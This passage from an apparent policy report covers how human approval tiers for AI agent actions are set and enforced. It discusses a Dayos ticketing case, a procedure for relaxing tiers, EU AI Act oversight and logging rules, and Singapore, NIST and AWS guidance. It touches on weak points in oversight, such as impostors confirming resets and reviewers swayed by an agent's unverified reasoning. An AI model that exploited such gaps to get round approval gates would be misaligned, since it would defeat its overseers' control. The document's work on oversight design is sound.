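| **Regulator** | Can bind companies and protect outsiders | May get more blame for accidents than for delays | Usually years |

The deploying organisation has the strongest claim to set the tiers, because reversibility depends heavily on context. Bahidika would let each deployer decide how to measure stakes and reversibility, provided it documents its choices and others can audit them.

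IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent and cut its licence costs by $121,000 a year. Dayos scored each type of ticket for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets alone, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions and live software.

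Most of this is sensible, but the first group includes password resets and access requests, which Dayos considers fully reversible. The agent proposes a solution and the person who raised the ticket confirms it. If that person is an impostor, the confirmation is worthless, and a second reset won't take back any data they have copied. Unless the agent reliably checks who is asking, these tickets belong in a stricter tier. An outside reviewer who didn't stand to gain from the savings might have questioned their classification.

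Tool makers can describe a command's effects better than anyone else, but they can't know whether a customer has a backup. Since a maker has little to gain from exaggerating a tool's dangers, a "destructive" label deserves more trust than a "read-only" one. A deployer that can't verify a supplier's claims can limit what the supplier's agent can reach. For example, the drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, confines agents built into outside software to that software by default.

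A shared registry would save thousands of companies from testing the same tools. But an incorrect entry would affect every gate that used it, and careful people disagree about ratings. When Bahidika converted three annotators' ratings of AI incidents into tiers, their agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is only indirect evidence about grading tools, but a registry should still publish the evidence for each grade and any disagreements about it. Hsu and colleagues add that shared assessments can reduce the work of checking a deployment but can't replace the check, because tools may behave differently in combination.

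**A standards body** could define the terms and specify what counts as evidence. The proposal by Hsu and colleagues is an early attempt to do this for banks. Three of its six authors work for MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, so they have an interest in the outcome. However, the proposal would allow results from any software that meets its requirements.

**Regulators** are the only candidates that can force a reluctant company to comply. But they are slow, as drug scheduling shows, and agencies can disagree about which of them decides. They may also depend on standards bodies. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were late.

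Dividing the work is probably best. Tool makers and a registry would describe what each action does, and the deployer would assign its tier. A regulator would set a minimum tier for a few actions that can seriously harm people outside the company, such as disclosing medical records. The gate would then apply the strictest tier. The person at the company who approves the tiers shouldn't be on a team whose targets depend on automation.

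Liability can also reduce the deployer's conflict of interest, because a company that pays for its agent's mistakes has less reason to skip a worthwhile approval. Bahidika argues that responsibility should follow control. Developers would answer for foreseeable failures of the system, deployers for how they configured it, and users for the goals they set. The party best able to insure against the remaining failures, usually the deployer, would pay for them.

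### Moving an action up or down a tier

Making a tier stricter should be quick. A manager who sees a problem should be able to move the action at once and explain afterwards. The exception is an action where delay does serious harm, such as locking a stolen account. Making a tier more lenient should take longer:

1. The team names the exact action and its limits, such as refunds of $500 to $750 to the original card.
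2. It sets a pass mark before collecting evidence. Utah's first contract with Doctronic had none.
3. The gate records what the new rule would have allowed, while managers continue to make the decisions.
4. Someone outside the team reviews the results and, if the action is supposed to be reversible, runs a restore drill.
5. The new rule starts with a small share of cases and has an expiry date.
6. The action returns to its old tier if the rule expires, a drill fails or a serious error occurs.

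Suppose careful reviewers find no mistakes in 1,000 refunds of this size, which average $620. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.3%, so the expected loss without approval is at most about $1.86 per refund. If a manager paid $60 an hour spends two minutes on each refund, the review costs $2, so the shop can reasonably let the agent make these refunds alone, within its daily limits.

That evidence applies to the agent as the shop tested it. Hsu and colleagues list changes that would normally cancel an assurance claim, including a new kind of use, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control and a model update that could alter tested behaviour. Any of these changes should also prompt a review of the tier assignment.

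Strict tiers also need review dates. Otherwise, a restriction made in haste after an accident may last for years, as temporary drug restrictions have. If the agent is never allowed to take an action, the company will have no record to justify allowing it. Schedule I creates the same problem for drug research, but a software company can collect at least some of the evidence in a test environment.

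### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act regulates uses of AI, not individual actions. Its rules on logging and oversight cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and probably would not apply to a shop's refund agent.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already in use by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

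The requirements are in the European Commission's texts of *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*:

- **Logging (Article 12):** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, in enough detail to identify risks and monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance.
- **Oversight (Article 14):** the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely.
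- **Deployers' duties (Article 26):** the deployer must assign overseers who have the competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

A log could meet Article 12 without recording the approver, the rule or the saved state. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve irreversible actions in advance, although two people must normally confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Being able to reverse an output helps little once an agent has sent a message, so requiring approval beforehand serves Article 14's purpose better than a stop button alone.

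Companies may also overestimate how much evidence of oversight they have. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisational chart isn't enough. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office appoint independent auditors to help it and order some companies to preserve data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the office has exclusive authority over systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. That would probably include Claude Code and Codex. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems.

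### Guidance in Singapore, the United States and industry

Singapore's framework is much closer to grading individual actions, though it is guidance, not law. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published the current version, 1.5, in May and updated it in June. The framework recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour (such as choosing a delivery route twice the median length), and wherever users have set their own limits. It also recommends that an agent have no more authority than the person who authorised it, that organisations record each delegation, and that, where possible, they enforce limits through access controls instead of written instructions to the agent.

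US standards work has concentrated on the earlier problem of identifying agents and controlling their access. In February 2026, a NIST cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, including how existing identity standards could apply. The paper asked for comments and imposes no duties. In April, US regulators issued new guidance for banks on managing model risk, but Hsu and colleagues report that it excludes generative and agentic AI.

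Cloud companies already recommend tiers to their customers. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those an agent may take alone, those it may take while notifying an operator, and those that need approval. A gateway outside the agent enforces the tiers, and an automated filter removes requests that break policy before a person sees them. The guidance recommends logging each reviewer's identity, reasons and time of decision, and checking whether the queue of requests is growing.

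If a reviewer doesn't respond, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. That default is usually to refuse, but going ahead may be safer for an urgent protective action, so the operator has to choose the default for each action. AWS also recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning. A gate should label that reasoning as unverified, since reviewers could approve a mistake if they find it persuasive.
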